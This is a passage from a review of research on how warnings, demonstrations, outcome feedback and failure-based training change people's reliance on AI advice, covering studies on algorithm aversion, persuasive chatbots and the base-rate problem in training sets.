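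The evidence that wording matters is weaker than Vicente and Matute's summary suggests. They conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy, and the averages point that way, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, the only groups that reliably differed were the "20% wrong" group and the group that had read nothing, and they differed only in the second half of the assisted samples. Earlier work by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute review, found that people accepted less advice when they had any information about accuracy, however it was phrased. The second experiment supports warnings more strongly, because the gap between the warned and unwarned groups lasted for the whole task.

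The warnings did not make people worse at classifying the samples that the AI got right. In the first experiment, people who had read about the 20% error rate misclassified 7% of the hardest of these samples, while people who had read nothing misclassified 5%. Almost nobody in either group got the easier ones wrong. So in this task extra caution clearly helped and did little or no harm.

People didn't need the AI, because they could see for themselves which colour predominated. In the third experiment, which added a group that worked alone, people with AI support made more errors than the unassisted group, even when they had read the warning. The warning only partly reduced the harm caused by the AI's advice.

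### When telling people to be sceptical doesn't help

The task was much harder in Peters and Scharlau's study, where participants told to be sceptical gained less from correct advice. Some participants had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Others had to work out from examples a rule for sorting geometric shapes, which combined colour, proportions and curvature. On their own, participants had a d′ of about 0.95, where d′ here measures how well they told the two categories apart. With the AI's advice they reached 1.83, so they would have done much worse if they had rejected all of it.

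Participants given the sceptical instruction read that the AI's errors can be very obvious to humans, that intuition is a useful guide even to the less obvious ones, and that they should use the advice but decide for themselves when to rely on it. Correct advice raised their d′ by 1.4, compared with 1.5 in the group with neutral instructions, and incorrect advice lowered it by 0.64, compared with 0.68.

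It is safer to say that the sceptical instruction did not help than to say, as Peters and Scharlau conclude, that it made performance worse. The overall gain from the AI was 0.85 with the instruction and 0.89 without it, and the ranges of uncertainty around the two figures overlap heavily. Across four versions of the experiment, two in a laboratory and two online, the instruction appeared to help in one, appeared to harm in another, and made little difference in the remaining two. People who had read it switched to the AI's answer as often as those who had not, in about 39% of the cases where their first answer differed from the AI's.

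These results are compatible with Vicente and Matute's because the two studies made different comparisons. Vicente and Matute's unwarned participants had read nothing suggesting that the AI could make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau's neutral group had read that some errors may still occur, so their experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one. The first mention of error may produce most of the effect, and a stronger warning may add little.

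The kind of error also differed. In the tissue experiments, the AI failed on one recognisable type of sample, and anyone who looked carefully could see the failure. In the image experiments, errors were random, so they formed no pattern, and participants often lacked the skill to spot individual mistakes. A warning to be careful is useful only to users who can tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the others can respond only by accepting less of the AI's advice in general.

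The "can make mistakes" notice beneath a chatbot is a general warning of the kind Vicente and Matute tested. By this reasoning, the notice should help a programmer who runs the code before using it more than a patient who asks about an unfamiliar drug. Peters and Scharlau also consider their findings relevant to such disclaimers, but their mock AI gave only a category label, with no explanation. A chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with fluent reasons, which could make the error easier or harder to catch.

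### How often it fails and when it fails

Telling people that 20% of recommendations were wrong reduced errors from 29% to 13%. Telling them that AI systems are fallible is less precise, but it reduced errors by a similar amount, from about 30% to 17%, in an experiment with different participants and slightly different samples. Neither statement identified which samples to watch. The correct description of the cruise control was specific in a more useful way, because drivers learned from it which situations the system could not handle. They could then relax on an open stretch of road and pay attention when one of those situations came up.

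The same distinction mattered in the two-task example. Ventura and colleagues' demonstration of fragility falls in between. Participants were told that conditions such as blur and poor lighting could change the classifier's output, but they had no way to find out whether such conditions had made any of the 15 predictions in front of them wrong.

The driving results also show that a description of a failure can change behaviour without direct experience, when it names a situation that the user will recognise. Drivers who had only read about the problems slowed their work on the other task at the first relevant situation. The effect of a description fades if nothing happens to confirm it. The effect of practice with a failure might last longer, but none of these experiments compares the two over the same period.

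In *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) treat calibrated trust as something to teach through practice. They want learners to use a model, then modify it, and finally build their own. In a lesson on classifying animals, for example, pupils sort picture cards by hand, draw the rules as a decision tree and then program it. With the skin classifier, users would blur a photograph themselves and predict what will happen to the score before they look. This is a reasonable extension of the demonstration Ventura and colleagues used, but Haritz and colleagues offer a teaching framework and report no trial of whether it changes people's reliance on AI.

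They report from earlier research that people who know more about AI tend to trust an opaque system less, while people who see practical value in a system tend to rely on it more. A general lesson on how machine learning works could therefore lower trust in general, just as a vague warning can, unless it also teaches learners to recognise when a particular system does badly.

### Accurate estimates and poor decisions

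At the end of their first experiment, Vicente and Matute asked participants what share of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The true figure was 16.7%. People who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22.3%. Those who had read that 20% were wrong averaged 27.3%, and those who had read that 80% were correct averaged 35%.

By the usual test of calibration, the uninformed group had the most accurate view of the system, but it also followed wrong advice most often. Its members had a fair idea of how often the AI failed, yet they accepted its advice on samples they could have judged correctly by looking. The groups that had heard about the errors overestimated how often they occurred but made better decisions.

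This makes Ventura and colleagues' results harder to interpret, because they consist entirely of ratings. An introduction might leave people's estimates unchanged or slightly worse, yet still lead them to check the next case more carefully. People might also give well-calibrated ratings after an introduction and then accept whatever the system tells them. Testing how the examples affect what people accept would require showing one group confirmed errors and another confirmed successes from the same system, then recording which right and wrong answers each group accepted.

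## Do users learn from failures that nobody points out?

Researchers can tell people in an experiment which of a system's answers were wrong, but in everyday use nobody points out the errors. Some are obvious anyway, as when cruise control fails to brake or a program won't run. A wrong date in a well-written summary, however, looks just like a right one, so someone can read many such errors and still feel that the system has never failed them.

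### One error in 200 answers

Suppose a system gets 5% of its answers wrong and a user checks one answer in ten, picked at random. Over 200 answers, the system makes about ten errors, and the user finds one of them on average. The chance that all 20 checked answers are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so more than a third of such users will have no evidence from their checks that the system makes errors.

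Learning where a system fails takes even longer. If the user's work divides evenly into ten kinds of task with the same error rate, finding an average of one error in each kind takes about 2,000 answers, assuming every check on a wrong answer exposes the error. If only half of those checks do, it takes about 4,000.

People don't choose at random what to check, either. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, which are false statements that sound plausible. Of the 187 who used such systems, 38% said they always checked the output, 51% checked some of it and 11% checked none. Many of those who checked selectively based their choice on how much a mistake would matter or whether an answer looked odd. Checking the important answers limits the damage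 from errors, but users who check the odd-looking ones will mostly find errors they already half suspected, and may conclude that the system's mistakes are easy to spot.

About two-thirds of these users had noticed a hallucination, and another 14% weren't sure. 49% said hallucinations hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation rather than losing it in general. But the survey can't show whether the adjustments were accurate, because it didn't record which answers people accepted or whether those answers were right. Some people who said they always checked also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

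At least two of the people who reported a large loss of trust apparently first learned about hallucinations from an example in the questionnaire. One wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure. The example lowered this person's trust but gave them no way to tell which of those answers to doubt.

### Four conversations, then a test

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable a chatbot is by talking to it. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic, probability and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. In the first two experiments, people got about half the questions right. Participants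 then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. Depending on the participant's group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. People in the feedback groups learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how many people adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

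| Experiment | Final question | Chatbot always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, feedback | One the person was unsure of | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | One the person was unsure of | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, feedback | One the person had right and felt sure of | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | One the person had right and felt sure of | 38% | not tested | 48% |
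| 4, feedback | One the person felt sure of | 90% | 55% | not tested |

After exclusions, the first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 American students, and the fourth had 386 adults recruited online, some of whom acted as advisers. The first three used GPT-4.5 and the fourth used GPT-5.

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was as persuasive as one that had been right all four times. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that people preferred the chatbot that was always wrong. The first two experiments are harder to compare because they took place at different times, but the third randomly assigned whether people got feedback and confirmed the pattern.

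The 67% figure is a rate of overreliance. In the third experiment, the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer to the final question, after people had given the correct answer with about 95% confidence. Among people who had seen four confirmed successes, 67% abandoned their correct answer, compared with 38% of those whose chatbot had been just as accurate but who had received no feedback. With roughly 50 people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The confirmed successes were in effect a polished demonstration of the chatbot, and they made people more likely to be misled by its first failure.

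Four confirmed failures brought the figure down to 21%. But this doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, because all the advice on the final question was wrong. In the first experiment, the chatbot's final answer was right for about half of the participants, and average accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. The chatbot's errors also followed no pattern by topic, so people could learn how often it was wrong but not which answers were likely to be wrong.

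Feedback also helped people less when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% of these people adopted the answer of a chatbot that had just been wrong all four times, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

Half of the participants in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint naming an answer instead of having a conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So people need feedback to learn whether to trust even the simplest advice, and persuasive conversation is not the only obstacle to learning this.

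### Why doubts didn't add up

People did resist some of the errors at the time. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, those without feedback changed their minds to agree with the chatbot in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. In the second experiment, people also rated the always-correct chatbot as making errors less often than the others. But on the final question, they followed good and bad chatbots about equally often.

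Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. This is reasonable, since a person who disagrees with a chatbot may be wrong.

People who get no feedback judge a system partly by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 people to predict whether participants in a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again. Each person worked with one of three models. On the first 20 cases, which most people felt sure about, all three models were right 70% of the time, but they agreed with the majority's answer 40%, 70% or 100% of the time. All three then gave identical advice on ten harder cases. People who had experienced the most agreement followed this advice more often than those who had experienced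 the least, and the trend was similar for right and wrong advice.

Agreement is a useful clue to a chatbot's accuracy when people's confident answers are usually right. An accountant who catches a chatbot contradicting a tax rule she knows well has evidence that it makes mistakes. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue by using four opening questions, half of which participants had confidently got wrong, and having the chatbot agree with them on half. Experts working in their own field would probably learn more without feedback than these students did. But anyone who judges systems by agreement will trust one that shares their mistakes more than one that could correct them.

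Lu and Yin then repeated the experiment with 466 people and told them after the first 20 cases that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. How much people relied on the model now depended mostly on this figure, and agreement no longer made a measurable difference. A single overall figure was enough to replace agreement with a better guide, but people couldn't use it to identify which of the next ten cases needed care.

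### Human advisers and ordinary mistakes

In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and the researchers told each adviser which answer to argue for. Everyone received feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. In the first conversation, GPT-5 already won 83% of disagreements, against 50% for human advisers.

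A good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, 90% of people adopted GPT-5's answer if it had been right in all four earlier conversations, and 55% if it had been right in two. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the human advisers were not experts, and even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. People may have discounted the human advisers' good record because their reasons were poor. Everyone in this experiment received feedback, so it can't show whether people are better at noticing a human adviser's errors than an AI's when nobody points them out.

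With feedback, trust in chatbots fell after failures but also seems to have risen after successes, although Jones and colleagues conclude that it starts high and is lost rather than gained. In their first experiment, the share of disagreements won by the always-wrong chatbot fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, while the always-right chatbot's share rose from 80% to 95%. Confirmed successes seem to have raised acceptance in the third experiment too. High initial trust does leave less room for gains.

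These chatbots were told to persuade and allowed to invent facts. An assistant that is simply mistaken might argue less skilfully or express some doubt, which would make its errors easier to catch. But people will rarely use a product that is wrong every time, and occasional errors are harder to notice. GPT-5 also made some unintended mistakes in the experiment. When it argued about the billiard ball, it repeatedly put Mount Everest at around 0.15 mm on that scale, when the correct height is about 0.04 mm. An error like this, inside an otherwise correct argument, is closer to what users meet in practice than a chatbot defending a false answer.

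Participants also had no financial incentive to be right, and they completed all five conversations in one session. People who have more at stake, or who have used an AI for months, might learn more from unconfirmed errors.

### Feedback doesn't always improve decisions

Most research on people working with AI leaves out feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Only ten included groups who were told the correct answer after each case, and none varied the feedback experimentally. The typical study had 30 cases and no practice.

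The re-analysis compared each human–AI combination with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combinations tended to do worse by 0.17 standard deviations without feedback and better by 0.12 with it, but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people can find out that it was wrong. But the studies differed in many other ways, and only 24 of their 370 results came from groups with both explanations and feedback.

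Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, did assign feedback at random, and their results are less encouraging. In two experiments with a total of 1,511 people, participants estimated the chance that a speed-dating couple would want a second date, then saw the estimate of a model with 79% accuracy and revised their own. Some learned the actual outcome after each case. This feedback made people move further towards the model's estimates, but it improved their predictions only slightly, and reliably in only one experiment. Explanations did not measurably improve predictions, with or without feedback, so the experiments did not reproduce the pattern Berger and colleagues found across studies.

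Feedback also made people's revisions more extreme. The share that went beyond the model's estimate rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often went against the model's advice after a case where it had done worse than their own first estimate. Ahn and colleagues count any revision beyond the model's estimate as overtrust, but going somewhat beyond it still tended to improve predictions.

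Chance probably explains part of the weak result. A model that gives couples a 70% chance of a second date will seem wrong three times in ten even if its estimates are perfect, and people who react to each outcome will abandon good advice. Jones and colleagues used questions with settled answers and chatbots that differed greatly in accuracy, so people could learn something from four cases.

### What the feedback should contain

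Feedback has to include the correct answer. For a two-choice question, users can then see whether the AI was right and, if they wrote down their own answer first, whether they were too. For a long summary, someone has to mark the sentence that is wrong.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people update their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Participants received no feedback, and the experiment found no learning over time in the group as a whole. The paper proposes testing feedback on the correct answer, on the AI's accuracy, and on both the AI's recommendation and the user's own judgement. This would show whether people learn about the AI, about themselves or about neither.

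Users need to know about their own errors because overriding the AI helps only if their judgment is better than the AI's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode its advice were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. If they had heard only about the AI's mistakes, they might have overridden it more often and done worse.

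Feedback should also identify the kind of case. In the earlier two-task example, users who know only the AI's total score can't tell on which task to follow it. Users who know its score on each task can see that it is weaker on B, but they also need their own scores to tell whether they would do better themselves.

Even with complete feedback, users need many cases to learn whether the AI is more accurate than they are. On task B, the AI is right 60% of the time and the user 75%. After 20 practice cases, about one user in five would, by chance, have seen the AI do at least as well as they did, and so would have no reason to stop following it on B.

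At work, the outcome may arrive late and have several possible causes. A job application can fail for many reasons besides the letter a chatbot helped to write. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies a version of this problem in a computer game. Several AI advisers make recommendations at each decision, and players can't tell from a poor final score alone which recommendation was at fault. The players' later strategies show how they responded to the outcome.

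Some outcomes never become known. In Lu and Yin's example, a college that turns down an applicant never learns how that student would have done. If a model advised the decision, the college can discover which students the model was wrong to recommend, but not which it was wrong to reject. The college could therefore judge the model to be better or worse than it is.

Instructors can avoid these delays and gaps during onboarding by using past cases with known answers and revealing each answer as soon as the user has committed to their own. Once real work begins, an employer can have someone check a sample of the output and report the results to users, or can plant errors. The sample should be random, because users who choose for themselves will mostly check answers that already look wrong.

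## Does showing failures make people reject a useful system?

The argument for hiding failures is strongest when a system outperforms its users on every kind of case they can tell apart and its errors follow no pattern they could learn. These users do best by accepting every answer. Knowing about the errors can't improve their decisions, because they can't tell which answers are wrong. It may also make them less willing to use the system, so a trainer who cared only about results would show them only successes.

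### People who saw a better forecaster make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence that people do reject a useful system after seeing it fail. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well each past applicant had done, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same details.

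One group saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, another made 15 forecasts and saw how those turned out, and a third did both. A control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own, with one choice covering all ten new applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them a dollar.

The model was the better choice in every group. On average it would have earned people $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. In another experiment, where people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, seeing the model's results also made them less likely to choose the model.

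Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster came within five percentiles. The bottom row gives the true shares, worked out from the average pay.

| What people had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No results | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| True share | about 18% | about 14% |

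Seeing the model's results made people's estimates of its performance more accurate. But they still overrated their own performance, so the model lost most or all of its apparent lead over them, and they made worse choices between the model and themselves.

The loss seems to be smaller when the model is clearly better. In two of the experiments, with 410 and 1,036 people, the task was to rank American states by number of airline passengers, and people made nearly twice as much error as the model. The correlation between seeing both sets of results and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the admissions experiment, but only 0.12 and 0.15 in these two. The participants and the number of practice cases also differed, so the model's larger lead may not fully explain the difference.

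These experiments also don't test a polished demonstration. The control group saw no forecasts, and its expectations were far too high. In the larger airline experiment, control participants expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only about six correctly. Any accurate record of its performance would have disappointed them. A polished demonstration might have raised their expectations further and made the first errors at work more damaging, as seems to have happened with the drivers who read an idealised description of cruise control.

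### When people can change the output

People who use AI at work can often edit a draft or overrule a recommendation, so they don't face the all-or-nothing choice in these experiments. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether this freedom matters. They asked 288 people to forecast students' percentiles on a maths test and told them all that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

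When people had to take the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. This rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to ten percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts. People who could move a forecast by up to ten percentiles moved it by only 4.7 on average. Those who could make changes also forecast more accurately than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model.

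In another experiment, how much people could change the model's forecasts made little difference to how many chose to use it. Allowing only small changes also led to better forecasts in the long run than allowing unlimited ones. An employer worried about rejection could therefore let staff make small corrections. Such corrections are easy to make to a number, but harder with a legal summary or a diagnosis, where a user either accepts a claim or doesn't.

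People don't always start out averse to algorithms. Collins, in *Algorithm aversion*, quotes a 2019 paper by Logg and colleagues on "algorithm appreciation", in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when participants were choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Similarly, people in the 2015 experiments were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. Experienced staff whose own judgement competes with the system may therefore be the most likely to reject it.

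Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti that suggests another explanation. People may be willing to risk a very bad forecast for the chance of a very good one, and may think human forecasters offer that chance. If so, seeing a system make consistent, moderate errors would discourage people from using it even if they had nothing against algorithms. But in the airline experiments, people in every group thought the model was more likely than a person to be exactly right, so this can't easily explain why they rejected it.

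### How many errors, and on which tasks

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, varied the number of failures in a demonstration of generative AI. They registered their predictions in advance and tested 577 American adults. Participants watched a tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts, and guessed each time whether it would succeed. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex.

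Participants then looked at eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to prompt the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. A random draw set the price, and they paid it only if their bid was at least as high. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. The right-hand column below shows the reward multiplied by the success rate in the demonstration.

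| Failures in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Bid the success rate would justify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Bids fell by only 6 cents when participants saw more failures, although the higher error rate justified a drop of 20 cents. One would expect a larger drop if each visible failure drove people away. Bids may have been low overall because participants doubted their own prompts or disliked the risk. Everyone saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't measure the effect of seeing the first one.

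In this experiment, people who had seen failures on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average to use the AI, and those who had seen failures on complex ones bid 25, a gap that could be due to chance. General expectations of AI did fall slightly further after failures on simple diagrams. People expect a capable tool to manage what they find easy, and in earlier studies by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, both cited by Anthis and colleagues, they thought a system less accurate when it erred on easy tasks. So a mistake on an easy task may affect what people say about AI more than what they will pay to use it.

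The exception was people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. Among them, those who saw five failures on simple diagrams bid clearly less than those who saw five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated, but these people may most resemble the newcomers who attend an introductory course.

The average bids don't show whether anyone learned which diagrams the tool tends to get wrong. Finding out would require comparing each group's bids for simple diagrams with its bids for complex ones. A person who had seen the tool fail only on complex diagrams should bid less for those but not for simple ones.

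### Serious errors and late errors

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested how the seriousness and timing of a single error affect trust. They asked 364 people to imagine working either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators protecting children. Each person saw a classifier label 14 images with either no mistakes or one false alarm. The false alarm was minor or serious and came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

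Trust averaged 2.72 when a serious error came last and 3.35 when a minor error came last. In the military setting, a serious final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error, while a minor final error did not measurably lower it. One participant wrote that the classifier "'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

Lower trust after a serious error may be accurate. A false alarm that could get someone killed matters more than one that hides a harmless photograph, and users should consider that when deciding how closely to check a system. But an error on the last image is no more informative about the classifier than the same error on the first, so its position shouldn't affect trust.

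The timing of the error had a small effect on average, with trust ratings of 3.11 after an early error and 3.01 after a late one. Freel and colleagues found that late errors did more harm when they were serious, but when they left out the people who had seen no error, this result could have been due to chance. They also conclude that people were less forgiving in the military setting, but their overall analysis found no reliable difference between the settings, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people. The experiment measured only trust ratings, so it can't show whether anyone would have stopped using the classifier.

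All of these errors were false alarms. Freel and colleagues cite *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, a 2019 study by Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett of ways to adjust users' expectations of such systems. It found that users react differently to false alarms and missed detections, and whether they accept a false alarm seems to depend on how serious the consequences of ignoring one would be. Preparing people for an imperfect assistant should therefore include telling them which way it tends to err. Someone who knows that a fraud detector raises many false alarms because its designers wanted it to miss very little may see the next one as an acceptable result of that choice rather than as a fault.

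### Debugging an AI system as training

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested a more active way of exposing people to AI failures. They had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants answered alone, then saw an AI's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. Participants judged ten reviews, worked through eight more, and then judged another ten.

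For 177 participants, the middle eight reviews were a debugging exercise. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading and said whether the AI's verdict was right. They then learned the correct answer and which highlights they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews as ordinary cases, without feedback. The AI was right on eight of the first ten reviews, four of the middle eight, and eight of the last ten.

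| Result | All trained groups: before | After | Failures-first group: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer | 36% | 39% | 41% | 39% |

After the exercise, people followed less of the right advice and about as much of the wrong advice. This was a change for the worse, since they would have scored 80% by accepting every verdict. But each set of ten reviews contained only two wrong verdicts, so the bottom row is very imprecise.

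He and colleagues suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have caused the drop in reliance. The evidence for this is weak, because they found no significant difference in how reliance changed across all the groups, including the one that had no debugging exercise. People may also have been tired towards the end of a session that lasted 51 minutes on average. The results show no sign that debugging helped, but they don't establish that it did harm.

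It is also unclear whether seeing the AI's wrong verdicts first mattered. Some participants saw those first, some saw its right verdicts first, and some saw them in random order. Use of right advice fell most in the group that saw the wrong verdicts first, and He and colleagues warn trainers against giving a bad first impression. But this group fell further because it started higher, and it ended at 29%, almost the same as the 30% for all trained participants. The differences between the orders were not significant.

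If anything, the experiment with the 14 images suggests the opposite, since people there tended to forgive an early error. But one early mistake followed by 13 successes looks like a lapse, whereas four wrong verdicts followed by four right ones make a system look unreliable. A trainer can't draw a firm rule from either result about the order in which to show failures and successes.

### The base-rate problem

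The debugging exercise could also have misled people because the AI was wrong in half of the training cases but only a fifth of the real ones. Any course built around failures is likely to have this problem, because it has to show failures at a much higher rate than users will see at work. People may then think a system is wrong half the time when it is wrong only 2% of the time.

This can happen even if the course teaches a real warning sign. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of its contract summaries wrong. It leaves page references out of 80% of the wrong summaries and 10% of the right ones. A trainer prepares 100 practice summaries, half of them wrong, and the staff will later read 1,000 summaries at work.

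| | Practice: 100 summaries | Work: 1,000 summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong, without page references | 40 | 16 |
| Right, without page references | 5 | 98 |
| Share of summaries without references that are wrong | 89% | 14% |

Staff who learned from the practice set would reasonably reject every summary without page references. At work, they would throw away 98 good summaries to avoid 16 bad ones. If they also knew the true error rate, they would check these 114 summaries instead, and could catch 16 of the 20 errors in the full 1,000. Missing page references are a useful warning sign in both cases, but a false impression of the error rate leads staff to reject summaries they should check.

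It is unclear how much the error rate in a training set affects people's estimates of an AI's accuracy. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study bid less after seeing more failures, so the rate in a demonstration has some effect, but a smaller one than the figures justified. In the study by He and colleagues, trained participants estimated before the exercise that the AI had been right on about 6.0 of the last ten reviews, and after it on about 5.9. The true number was eight both times. They were already underrating the AI before they saw it fail in half of the training cases, and the exercise barely changed their estimate. Training may therefore need to correct underestimation as well as avoid causing it.

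Trainers can avoid the problem by using the real error rate in practice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports a maze experiment that did this. For the easier mazes, the AI was wrong on two of ten practice questions and six of 30 test questions, or 20% of each. This approach works for a system that fails often. At an error rate of 2%, a trainee would need about 500 practice cases to see ten failures, and two out of three people who practised on 20 cases would see none. Courses on reliable systems therefore have to overrepresent failures and correct the impression this leaves in some other way.

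### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest correction is to state the true error rate. In the 2016 forecasting experiment, everyone knew the model's average error, but only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues later noted that in the 2015 experiments, most people who knew nothing about the model's performance chose it. The tasks differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but stating the error rate doesn't guarantee acceptance. An average error of 17.5 percentiles also sounds bad to someone who doesn't know that their own error would probably be larger.

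A trainer could compare the system's errors with human ones, an approach Dietvorst and colleagues tested in 2015. Across their five experiments, 741 people saw both the model's results and a human's, and 83% of them saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had seen neither. But they saw the results one case at a time and had to compare them in their heads. Giving people the totals might work better. In the airline task, where the model's lead was obvious, the drop in people choosing the model was smaller.

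There is limited evidence that showing successes alongside failures helps. The debugging exercise contained as many right verdicts as wrong ones, but people's use of right advice still fell. Putting the successes last may raise trust if late errors do more harm, but it wouldn't teach people anything about the system. Freel and colleagues list such ordering among the design patterns that could distort trust and suggest that regulators watch for it.

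Explaining why a system fails seems more promising, because users who know the cause can better predict when it will fail. Honest accounts of cruise control and the skin classifier did not undermine trust in them, but neither experiment tested whether an explanation stops people from rejecting a system after a failure. Explanations may also have limits. Freel and colleagues cite a study by Correia and colleagues in which explanations did little to repair trust in a social robot once its error had serious consequences.

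Of these remedies, letting people adjust the output has the best evidence. But it addresses whether people choose to use a system at all, and those who do can still overrule it when it is right. In the study by He and colleagues, participants were free to accept or reject each of the system's verdicts, and they rejected most of the correct ones that contradicted their first answer.

None of these experiments tested the combination needed in the contract example, where people practise on selected failures and also learn how rare such failures are. A trial could give two groups the same practice cases, tell only one group the true error rate, and count how many right and wrong answers each group accepts.

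## How are the failures worth showing chosen?

The simplest way to prepare practice cases is to draw them at random from a system's past work. But if the system errs on 2% of cases, two-thirds of trainees who practise on 20 cases will see no failures, just as if the failures had been hidden. Most of the others will see exactly one, which can't show them what kind of case the system tends to get wrong.

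A trainer could pick failures by hand instead. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) mentions an earlier study in which seven hand-picked examples made people better at detecting the failures of an AI that answered questions about pictures. But hand-picking works only if somebody already knows where the system fails, and the failures people remember may be odd or embarrassing ones that rarely matter at work.

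A failure is worth showing if users make better decisions after seeing it. That depends on how well they would do without the AI and whether they already distrust it on similar cases. Mozannar and his co-authors have published two methods that try to calculate this.

### A habit and a set of lessons

The 2021 method starts from a simple model of how people decide whether to rely on an AI. A person begins with a habit, such as using the AI whenever they feel unsure. Each practice case then adds a lesson made up of an action (use the AI or don't) and a radius (how similar a new case has to be for the lesson to apply).

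For each new case, the person recalls every lesson that covers it and follows the majority, giving more weight to the most similar practice cases. If none does, the person falls back on habit. Mozannar and colleagues base this on psychological research suggesting that people make complex decisions by recalling similar experiences.

To choose the lessons, a trainer needs a set of past cases with known answers and an estimate of how often the AI and the user get each kind right. The correct action for each case follows from a deferral rule:

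- rely on the AI if E[loss of the AI's answer] ≤ E[loss of the user's answer]
- otherwise, answer without it

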